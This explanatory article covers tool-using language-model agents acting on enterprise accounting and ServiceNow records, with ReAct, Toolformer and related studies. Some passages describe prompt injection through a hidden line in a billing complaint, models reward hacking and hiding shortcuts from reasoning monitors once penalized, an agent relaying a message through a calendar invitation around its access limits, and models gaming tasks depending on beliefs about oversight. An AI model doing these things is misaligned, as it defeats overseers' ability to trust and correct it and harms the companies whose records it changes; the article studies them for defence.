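# Tool-using language-model agents and existing enterprise systems: ReAct, Toolformer, Gorilla and the safety of acting on live records

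## What a tool call is and what lies behind it in a company

A tool-using agent is a computer program built around a large language model. The model takes in and produces text, so on its own it can explain how to cancel an invoice but cannot cancel one. To let it act, developers give the model a list of operations that other programs can carry out, and use ordinary software to run the operation specified in the model's output. The structured request in that output is a tool call, also known as a function call or an API call (an application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs). The agent works in a loop, making a call, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task ends.

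By 2022 researchers were using a method called ReAct to prompt models to alternate between written reasoning and actions. Companies have since connected agents to their enterprise systems, the software that runs their business. These include enterprise resource planning (ERP) programs, which record accounts and stock, and customer relationship management (CRM) programs, which hold customer records. Agents can do useful work in these systems, but a few have deleted live databases.

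A small, routine billing job involves most of the difficulties. A company has sent a customer two invoices for the same delivery, numbers 1041 and 1042, and the customer has complained. An agent must find the duplicate in the accounting system, issue one credit note against it, and close the complaint in the customer system. A credit note, or credit memo, is a document that cancels all or part of an invoice.

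### From text to a changed record

Before a model can call a tool, a developer must describe it: its name, a short statement of its purpose, and a schema listing its arguments and their types. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained its models on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." It receives the schema and later the results as text, but not the code that does the work.

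With the complaint and a description of a credit-note tool in its input, the model might write this:

```
{"name": "create_credit_note",
 "input": {"customer_number": "10000",
           "invoice_number": "1042",
           "amount": 1240.00}}
```

The accounts have not changed yet. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the text and picks out the tool's name and arguments. A real call also carries an identifier, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says is used to match each result to its request. A carefully built harness checks the arguments against the schema and may hold the call until a person approves it.

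The connector then turns the call into a request that the accounting system accepts. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a large connector, a gateway that Alibaba Cloud had run in production for eight months. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway authenticates the caller, looks up which system the tool belongs to, and rewrites the call as an ordinary web request, placing each argument in the address, the headers or the body. It also attaches whatever credential the target system requires to the outgoing request.

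The accounting system uses that credential to check whether the account behind the request may create credit notes. It has no access to the complaint or to the reasoning that led the model to pick invoice 1042.

The request to Business Central, an accounting product from Microsoft, is a few lines long. It contains an authorization token and a body with the date, customer number, currency and payment terms. If the request succeeds, the system stores the new record in its database and replies with the code "201 Created" and the record's details, including its number. The connector passes the reply back to the harness, which adds it to the model's input as text.

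The harness then sends the model everything so far, runs any calls in the response, appends the results and repeats until a response contains no calls. Correcting the double billing might take one call to search the customer's invoices, another to check payments, two to create and post the credit note and one to close the case. The closing message to the clerk ("I have credited invoice 1042") is also only text, and a model can produce it whether or not the credit note exists.

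### Why an accounting system is not a calculator

Using a calculator or a search engine doesn't change any records, so an agent that searches for the wrong thing can search again. Engineers call this read access, as opposed to write access, the ability to create, change or delete records. Microsoft's *salesCreditMemo resource type* lists one operation that fetches a credit memo, and others that create, update, delete or cancel one. By default, Business Central's MCP server only lets agents read records. To let an agent create, modify or delete records, or post documents, an administrator has to turn on those operations for each type of record, according to Microsoft's configuration guide.

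Writes persist, and in accounting they stay on record even after someone corrects them. Microsoft's *Correct or cancel unpaid sales invoices* explains that when a user cancels an invoice, Business Central posts a credit memo that reverses the ledger and stock entries, and the memo stays in the books for the auditors. Once the customer has paid any part of the invoice, the cancel option no longer works, and a person must create the credit memo by hand and reimburse the customer. The agent therefore has to look up whether the customer has paid any of invoice 1042 before it can choose the correct operation. A second credit memo issued by mistake would also be posted and would need its own correction.

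One write can also set off others. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, studied agents on ServiceNow, a platform on which companies handle IT requests and equipment. Their installation contained more than 4,000 business rules, small programs that run when a record changes. In a sample log, a single update to a support ticket produced 88 recorded changes across four tables. Much of that looks like bookkeeping, such as metrics and deadline timers, but some chains of updates have important effects. The researchers built one in which a workflow lowers a user's security clearance once the user holds more than three pieces of equipment, and the lower clearance triggers another workflow that takes away equipment above the new level. An agent that assigns two more items receives two success messages, even though the user has lost something assigned earlier.

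These rules differ from one company to the next, which limits how much a model can know in advance. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which fields an action would change, and scored the overlap between the predicted and actual changes. They used invented table structures so that memory of real ones would not help. Four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, scored 10 or 11 percent when they had to guess the rules and 38 to 42 percent when the rules were in their input. Knowing the particular installation's rules greatly improved the predictions, but they were still far from complete.

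Nair and colleagues think an agent can often read a company's rules from the live system, because ServiceNow stores them as records. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) argues that in production nobody can list all the rules or control when they change. Both papers use ServiceNow, which is a favourable case. The rules for an older accounting package may be in program code that no current employee has read, or in the habits of the staff.

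Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Nesting* that a large company runs tens to hundreds of systems, bought from different vendors in different periods, and that many of the older ones have no standard API. A legacy system is an enterprise system still in use whose interfaces predate agents. Some legacy systems accept only batch files, which they load overnight, so an agent can confirm that its file arrived but may have to wait until morning to find out that the system rejected a line. Others offer only the screens that employees use. Companies have long automated those screens with scripts that imitate a person's clicks and typing, but Wang and colleagues note that these scripts break easily when a screen changes.

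A connector often logs in through one shared account with broad permissions, because an administrator would have to update a narrower account every time someone added a task. This goes against the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. To correct the double billing, an agent would need permission only to read one customer's invoices, credit one of them and close one case. Real controls are usually coarser. The switches in Microsoft's guide separate types of record and types of operation, but not customers or amounts, so if they let an agent create a credit memo for one customer, they let it create one for any customer.

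### Four separate failures

An agent may get the double billing wrong because it chose the wrong tool, passed the wrong arguments, had the wrong permissions, or did not understand what its call would do. It is useful to distinguish these problems because fixing one often does not fix the others.

Choosing the right tool gets harder as the list grows. Li and colleagues tested a model on a public collection of tools, with every description in its input. It picked the right tool 92.4 percent of the time from a list of 15, and 78.2 percent of the time from a list of 640. Company catalogues are much longer. The cloud provider whose services Li and colleagues counted offers 23,284 operations. Company catalogues also contain tools that are easy to confuse. For example, "cancel invoice", "create credit memo" and "delete invoice" could all seem like the right response to a complaint about double billing.

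A tool call's arguments can be well formed but wrong. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces a call to match its schema, which prevents errors such as a missing field or a word where a number belongs. The model could still enter invoice 1041, the genuine one, instead of 1042. A more reliable remedy is to have ordinary code supply the value. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has, and gives the example of a refund tool with no order-number argument, where code supplies the number. In the billing case, the harness could set the customer number in the same way as soon as the complaint is open.

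When an account has too few permissions, the system visibly refuses its calls, but excess permissions can go unnoticed until a bad call goes through. Even correctly set permissions determine only whether an account may issue credit notes, not whether a particular customer is owed one.

The hardest of the four to notice is not knowing what the call changed. "201 Created" means only that a credit memo exists. Under Microsoft's rules, a corrective credit memo applies to the original invoice only when someone posts it, so an agent that closes the case at "Created" leaves the customer's balance unchanged. A lost reply is worse, because the agent cannot tell whether the credit memo went through, and a second attempt may credit the customer twice. Work that spans two systems can also stop halfway. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a customer record that updates while the comment on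 the related ticket fails. Similarly, a credit memo could be in the accounts while the complaint is still open in the customer system, where the next clerk or agent may well issue another credit memo.

Gupta and colleagues give a rough measure of this problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the tools' replies, it reached the goal in 32 percent of their longer tasks, but it did so without breaking a stated constraint in only 4 percent. When the researchers added a log of every database change, the figures rose to 58 and 30 percent. Newer models would probably do better on both measures. A stronger model can run more checks of its own, but it cannot learn about a side effect from a success message that does not mention it.

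### Accidents and attacks

All four failures can happen without anyone meaning harm. Anthropic (2026) argued in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that existing security guidance covers outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system, but has no good category for an agent that holds valid credentials, stays within its permissions and still does damage. One of the letter's examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The examples are hypothetical, and Anthropic sells the kind of system it describes, but the gap seems real, since an agent that credits both invoices because both matched its search is using access it was given.

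The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent takes text in the data it reads as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers join their own instructions and somebody else's content into one prompt, then rely on a boundary between the two. The model does not enforce that boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. In the indirect form, the attacker never uses the system directly and only plants text where the agent will come across it. For example, a customer could add a line in white type to the billing complaint, asking for a credit on every invoice since January.

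David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this, and compares the model to a deputy with special powers whom outsiders can always confuse. On that view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the most useful protection is a limit in ordinary code on what those tools can do. Such a limit also helps against accidents. Repeated ordinary runs give a fair estimate of how often an agent credits the wrong invoice by accident, but not of how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker who fails can reword the message and try again.

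### What each kind of study can answer

Prompting experiments change the text given to the model but not the model itself, and show whether writing out the task differently leads to better calls. Training experiments change the model, and can show whether it can learn when a call is worth making and how to fill it in. Studies of adoption and system design are closer to company practice. They describe how firms connect agents to the software they already own, though firms that abandoned the attempt seldom write it up. Benchmarks run an agent through the same tasks many times, often in a simulated company, and check the records afterwards. The resulting success rates hold for those tasks and that setting.

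The evidence on safety is of other kinds. A staged attack shows that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how often anyone exploits it. Incident records document real harm, but they rarely count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. In a controlled experiment on damage, researchers can vary the model, the permissions and the means of recovery one at a time to find out which makes the difference. Some designs also come with stated guarantees, for instance that a repeated request will never create a second credit note. A proof of such a guarantee rests on the design's assumptions, and a company has to check for itself whether a twenty-year-old accounting system satisfies them.

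## Prompting experiments: ReAct and the interleaving of reasoning and action

ReAct began as a prompting method. Until 2022, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers but cannot look anything up. In other systems, a model chose actions, such as searches or clicks, with little or no written reasoning. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and acting, so that each result could change the plan and the plan could guide the next action.

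### A thought as an action

At step t, an agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t from a set A of permitted actions. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

```
c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)
```

The language model is the policy, π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action in that context. Choosing well is difficult when the right action depends on several unstated inferences. ReAct therefore enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world or return an observation. It only adds text to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and the model can use that text in its next choice.

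For the customer with two invoices for one delivery, a run might go like this:

```
Thought 1:     The customer reports two invoices for one delivery.
               I need to compare them.
Action 1:      search_invoices[customer 10000]
Observation 1: 1041, delivery D-77, 1240.00
               1042, delivery D-77, 1240.00
Thought 2:     Both are for D-77, so the later one, 1042, is the
               duplicate. I must check for payments before crediting it.
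Action 2:      get_payments[invoice 1042]
Observation 2: none
Thought 3:     The customer has paid nothing, so I can credit it in full.
Action 3:      create_credit_note[invoice 1042, 1240.00]
Observation 3: credit note 2087, status: draft
Thought 4:     A draft does not change the balance. I need to post it
               before I close the complaint.
Action 4:      post_credit_note[2087]
```

Without Thought 2, the model would have to go straight from two nearly identical invoices to a payment check. But that thought also contains a guess that the later invoice is the wrong one, which nothing in the first observation proves. Once the guess is in the context, every later step builds on it.

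Yao and colleagues did no training for their main experiments. They used few-shot prompting, which meant putting a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each example was a human-written trajectory, the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one run. The question-answering examples had a thought before every action, while those for longer tasks had only occasional thoughts, and the model's output determined when a new one appeared.

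### What the 2022 experiments found

Two of the four tests were about facts. HotpotQA consists of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer, and in FEVER the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or lacks the evidence. The model could search for a page and see its first five sentences, look up a phrase on it, or give its answer. The researchers deliberately made this search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

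The other tests required longer series of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real product listings, where the agent must buy a product that matches a written request.

To find out which parts of their examples mattered, Yao and colleagues removed the actions and observations to make chain-of-thought prompts, and removed the thoughts to make action-only prompts.

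| Method (percent correct or successful) | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Majority of 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 (best of 6 prompts) | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 (best of 6 prompts) | 40.0 |
| Best combination | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
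| Trained system for comparison | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought, and even than answering without reasoning first. The best result came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, falling back on a majority vote among reasoning-only attempts. On FEVER, the opposite order worked best, with ReAct taking over when the vote was split. Both methods use the model's memory and the search tool as a check on each other.

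The gains were much larger on the tasks with many actions. ReAct's 71 percent on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts. The average was 57 percent, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48 percent, beat the best prompt without thoughts. The comparison with trained systems is less impressive than it looks, because Yao and colleagues left out a fine-tuned GPT-2 that had done much better than the 37 percent in the table. They excluded it because its training covered all the task types together. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6 percent of the time.

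The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought, and labelled what had gone right or wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47 percent of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23 percent came from searches that found nothing useful, and in most of the rest the answer was right but did not match the expected wording. These percentages are rough because they come from about 50 failures per method.

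A loop like that does little harm when the action is a Wikipedia search, but an agent that repeats "create credit note" leaves a new record each time. The 2022 experiments could not have shown such damage, because Yao and colleagues excluded dangerous actions. The model could not edit Wikipedia, and no purchase on WebShop was real. The results are therefore evidence about finding information and completing tasks where a wrong action wastes only time. The researchers warn in their ethics statement that connecting a model to outside systems could lead it to look up private information or take harmful actions.

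### Did the interleaving matter?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked where the gain on ALFWorld came from. They kept the game and the original code and changed only the worked examples in the prompt. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 games, but tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 because of the cost.

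In one variation they moved all the thoughts in an example to the start, before the first action. In another they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompt-engineering phrase that held no information about the task. In a third, both examples came from a different kind of task. A model that had to put an object somewhere, for instance, saw only examples of examining one.

| Success on ALFWorld (percent) | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
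|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeded because the model copied a pattern from examples that closely resembled the task, not because of the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. The evidence against interleaving is fairly good for the GPT models, which gained 17 to 20 points when the thoughts came first. Claude 3 Opus solved about four fewer games out of 60, which could easily be chance.

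The claim about content is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models, fell from 56.6 to 30 percent with placebo thoughts, and did the same with thoughts that only explained past failures. It scored 53.3 percent when the examples contained failed actions and no advice about what to do next, so unhelpful thoughts may have hurt its performance more than missing ones. Yao and colleagues had also found that content mattered. PaLM's best score on ALFWorld fell from 71 to 53 percent when they limited the thoughts to restating the situation and the current goal.

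The strongest result is in the last column, where every model's performance collapsed. Much smaller changes could have the same effect. When Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, so that an example mentioned a cupboard where the game had a cabinet, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6 to 1.6 percent, though GPT-3.5-Instruct's improved slightly. The billing equivalent would be a prompt whose examples say "credit note" for a system that calls the same document a "credit memo".

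Part of the collapse may have occurred because the model also learned the game's commands from the examples, and examples of examining an object may never show how to phrase the command for putting one down. The problem was not specific to ReAct, since GPT-3.5-Turbo still dropped from 46.6 to 10.4 percent with the thoughts moved to the start when both examples came from another task. This looks like a weakness of few-shot prompting in general, at least with the models of that time.

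### How far the objection reaches

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one game. Their experiments don't bear on the results on HotpotQA and FEVER, where an action retrieves facts that the model may not have. Developers now also rely much less on worked examples, since current models can write a call from a tool's description alone. An objection about how closely the examples resemble the task hardly applies when the prompt contains no examples.

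Models are still sensitive to small changes in their input, however. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn conversations to the standard system prompt improved the results of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, by at least as much as the gains that researchers usually credit to reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.) Models also scored 6 to 8 percent higher when they received the conversation history in their own message format than when they received it as a single block of text.

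A reported gain of a few points from a new way of arranging thoughts and actions may actually come from a better-worded prompt. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move multi-turn scores by up to about 3 percent. They did not test the largest models, whose scores may vary less.

### Models trained to think between calls

Yao and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning could reverse their prompting results. On the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct-generated trajectories that ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. The researchers'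 explanation is that training on answers alone teaches a model to memorize facts, whereas training on trajectories teaches it how to find them.

Developers now train models to interleave reasoning and action. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a Chinese family of models whose fine-tuning data mixes thoughts with actions and observations, whereas older reasoning data put all the thinking in one block before the answer. The models then undergo reinforcement learning on agent runs that may contain thousands of actions.

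Even a model that reasons well can fail to pick up this habit when given a tool. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes 400 runs in which Qwen3 reasoning models had a Python tool for hard mathematics problems but made almost no calls and kept reasoning in text. An agent in the billing case could similarly reason at length about whether the customer had probably paid, when one call would have settled it.

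Some evidence suggests that reasoning just before a call is useful. *PRIOR* (2026) tracked models through reinforcement learning after they had been fine-tuned in different ways. In two of the three training runs, the thoughts before the first three calls grew longer as training went on. The paper suggests that attempts with more planning tended to end in correct answers, so training reinforced them. This link between planning and correct answers is a correlation, and an attempt could also contain more planning because the problem suited the model.

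A cleaner test is whether keeping a model's earlier thoughts in its context improves its performance. In ReAct's notation, a thought becomes part of the context for every later step, but developers often drop old thoughts to save space and pass on only the calls and their results. Liu and colleagues found that keeping the thoughts raised the multi-turn scores of the two Qwen3 models by about 3 to 5 percent. *DeepTool* (2026), which covers a model trained to think between calls, reports improvements on all seven of its benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems where the model was already strong. The paper attributes the improvements to the model not having to work out its earlier conclusions again from the tool results.

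The benefit does not carry over to every kind of task. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested a Qwen model in open-ended conversations, including bargaining and persuading people to donate. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered three of the four outcomes and raised only the bargaining result. The paper's own method did better on all four with 35 to 62 percent fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text a model writes) per decision. Correcting invoices is closer to the tool-calling tests, because the agent's earlier reasoning holds partial results, such as which invoices it has already ruled out. If the agent must also calm an angry customer, that part of its work is closer to the open-ended conversations.

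More thinking can also make an action less likely to succeed. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus on simulated physical tasks with their thinking modes on and off. Thinking improved perception and planning, but significantly lowered success on actions that needed precision, such as alignment. Filling in an invoice number isn't much like lining up an object, so this result is at most a reason to measure planning and action separately.

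### Planning first, or writing a program

An agent could write the whole plan before acting, instead of reasoning between every two actions. It could also write a short program that makes several calls, with conditions in the code that determine what happens next.

Verma and colleagues came closest to testing planning first with a variation that moved the thoughts to the start, and it did well. But they changed only the examples, and the model still saw the result of each action before choosing the next, so the experiment does not support fixing every step in advance. In the billing case, a fixed plan to cancel invoice 1042 would fail if the customer had already paid part of it.

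A program can handle that case if its author anticipated it. From a single model output, it could fetch the invoices, pair those with the same delivery number, check for payments and credit the later invoice in each pair. This saves the model many rounds of reading results and writing calls, and ordinary code does not lose its place in a long list. The risk is that the program acts on results before the model has processed them. If the company sometimes sends two genuine invoices for one delivery, a program that runs over the whole customer list could wrongly credit hundreds of them, whereas an agent making one call at a time might have detected the problem by the third. A sensible compromise is to let programs read records freely but require the agent to make a separate call for each write.

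Most experiments on code come from other kinds of work. *AIR* (2026) trained vision-language models to write and run code in the middle of their reasoning. More than 95 percent of the tool calls succeeded, and the interleaved version had advantages over the alternatives tested. However, when the model made too many calls for too long during training, its output became increasingly random until the training collapsed.

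*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about images. It learned to use tools for zooming and cropping, then gradually stopped using them and stayed accurate. An otherwise identical agent that never had the tools finished at 58.1 percent, 1.1 percent lower, so part of the small gain came from practising with tools in training rather than from calling them. This can happen when the whole image is already in the input. However much an agent had practised, it would still need to look up whether a particular customer paid this morning.

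### Do the thoughts show why an agent acted?

Yao and colleagues presented readable reasoning as one of ReAct's advantages. A person could inspect the thoughts to see the basis for a decision, and could edit one to correct the agent's course. A company that finds a wrong credit note in its books would want to use the trace in this way.

In two early models, a sensible-looking thought was a poor guide to the next action. Verma and colleagues found that the game did not allow 40 percent of the actions that GPT-3.5-Instruct produced right after a thought. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 80 percent.

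The written reasoning of later models is more informative. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks, to detect reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the job. GPT-4o could catch far more reward hacking by reading the reasoning than by watching only the actions and outputs.

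That advantage depends on how developers treat the reasoning in training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. During training, words connected with reward hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

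The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the thoughts into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In accounting, an agent penalized for writing "I have not checked the payments" could learn to leave out the sentence and still not check.

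Even at the start of that run, someone reading the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine. Other training choices may also influence the reasoning text, though less strongly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, for example, describes rewards for well-structured reasoning steps. These rewards concern form more than content, and it is an open question whether they make the reasoning less faithful.

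Some of a model's reasoning may also never appear as text. OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch story based on reporting by The Information and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The technique lets the model work partly outside the step-by-step thinking that most reasoning models write down. If the report is correct, even a complete log of Astra's written thoughts would omit part of how it reached a decision.

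A better way to find out why an agent acted is to change the circumstances and run it again. *why do models task game*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, uses this method to study shortcuts. It reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to take them depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. A company could investigate a disputed credit note the same way by running the agent on a copy of the accounts, several times with invoice 1042 unpaid and several times with it half paid. If the agent issues the same full credit either way, its written remark about checking for payments did not affect what it did.

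## Training experiments: Toolformer and learning when to call a tool

ReAct's worked examples showed the model which tools it had and roughly when to use them. Training can put that knowledge into the model, but it needs many examples of good calls, which are slow and expensive for people to write. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model generate its own examples from a handful that people wrote for each tool. They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system.

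### A filter based on prediction

The method takes ordinary web text and inserts calls at points where they would have helped. A sentence about an order might become:

```
The customer ordered 48 boxes at 25 euros each, or
[Calculator(48 * 25) → 1200] 1200 euros in total.
```

To get candidate calls, the researchers prompted GPT-J with a few examples and measured the probability that it would start a call at each position in a text. By default, they kept up to five positions where this probability was above 5 percent and sampled up to five calls at each. They then ran every candidate call and recorded the result.

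Many of the candidates are useless, so the next step is a filter. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For a call at position i in a text x_1, ..., x_n, the filter uses a weighted loss over the tokens that follow:

```
L_i(z) = − Σ_{j=i..n} w_{j−i} · log p(x_j | z, x_1, ..., x_{j−1})

w_t = w̃_t / Σ_s w̃_s,   where w̃_t = max(0, 1 − 0.2t)
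```

Here z is extra text placed in front of the passage. The unnormalised weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 3. The next token therefore carries a third of the total weight, and anything after the fifth token has no effect. The filter compares two versions of this loss:

```
L⁺ = L_i(call and result)
L⁻ = min( L_i(nothing), L_i(call without its result) )

keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f
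```

L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a question can itself help the model predict the text that follows. The call with its result therefore has to give a lower loss than both the call alone and the plain text.

Suppose the calculator's result raises the probability of "1200" from 0.05 to 0.8 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The token has a weight of 1/3, so the loss falls by ln(0.8/0.05)/3 = ln(16)/3 ≈ 0.92, and the call meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. Even a rise from 0.05 to 1 would reduce the loss by just under 1.0. If "1200" came four tokens later, its weight would be 1/15, the loss would fall by 0.18, and the call would fail both thresholds.

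Raising the threshold greatly reduces the amount of training data. The calculator had 3,680 examples at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0. Schick and colleagues used 1.0 by default but had to lower it to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. The scores are a reasonable but imperfect guide to usefulness. A search for the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gave that length, scored 2.08. But a search prompted by the advertising line "Catch this fast train to success!" returned a passage about a 1971 single and still scored 0.92.

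The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the surviving calls inserted. When the trained model writes an arrow, the software pauses generation, runs the call, inserts the result and resumes generation.

### What the 2023 tests found

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with plain GPT-J and with the original GPT-3, an OpenAI model about 25 times larger that had not been trained to follow instructions. They also tested Toolformer with its tool calls disabled, to separate the effect of the extra training from that of the tools.

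| Percent correct | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (LAMA): SQuAD | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Missing facts (LAMA): Google-RE | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Missing facts (LAMA): T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics: ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Mathematics: SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics: MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
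| Questions: WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Questions: Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Questions: TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Date calculations | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Training on examples of arithmetic roughly doubled GPT-J's score on ASDiv even without a calculator, but most of the gain came from calling the calculator. GPT-3 stayed ahead on the open questions, where Toolformer had only a simple search engine and could not rephrase a failed search. Translation helped in all six languages of a multilingual test, but Toolformer still did worse than plain GPT-J in some of them because the extra training on web text had lowered its performance in those languages. When the researchers repeated the method on smaller models with three of the tools, calls began to help only at about 775 million parameters.

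The results are weaker evidence that the model learned *when* to call a tool. Schick and colleagues had Toolformer start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, and at that setting it used a tool on 98 percent or more of the T-REx and WebQuestions items. With ordinary decoding, it made calls on 40.3 percent of the T-REx items. It scored 44.3 percent on the items it answered without a tool, compared with 34.9 percent on all items when calls were disabled, so it mostly used tools on the harder ones. On WebQuestions, however, it made calls on only 8.5 percent of the items, and its score hardly improved.

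Toolformer also can't use one tool's output as the input to another, because the researchers generated the calls for each tool separately. They add that small changes in wording affect whether it makes a call, that it doesn't account for how much computation a call takes, and that more than a million documents yield only a few thousand useful calculator examples.

### What a tool saves a model from memorizing

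*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a small model with a calculator can beat a much larger model without one. Its example is checking whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1 and c runs from 0 to 2M − 2. There are roughly 2M³ such equations, or about 2 billion when M is 1,000.

Let X be the training examples, θ the parameters of the trained model, and P the distribution that the examples come from. The mutual information I(X; θ | P) measures how much the parameters reveal about the particular examples, and so how much the model has memorized. Using an earlier theorem on memorization, Kang and colleagues argue that without a tool, any learning method with close to the lowest possible error must satisfy

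```
I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)
```

which means that the memorized information grows at least in proportion to M³. With a tool that checks the sum, the parameters no longer need to depend on the examples. Knowing X then tells us nothing more about θ, so, writing H for entropy (uncertainty),

```
I(X; θ | P) = H(θ | P) − H(θ | X, P) = H(θ | P) − H(θ | P) = 0
```

The result with the tool follows almost directly from the assumptions that the tool is always right and that the model always uses it correctly. The result without the tool holds only for a learner that must treat each sum as a separate fact. A program with the rule for carrying digits built in could check every equation without memorizing any. Kang and colleagues call the setting simplified and idealized, and offer it as an illustration. Their experiments fit the idea. A Llama model with a billion parameters got much worse at checking sums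 as the number of terms rose from three to ten, and having it write code for the check removed most of the drop.

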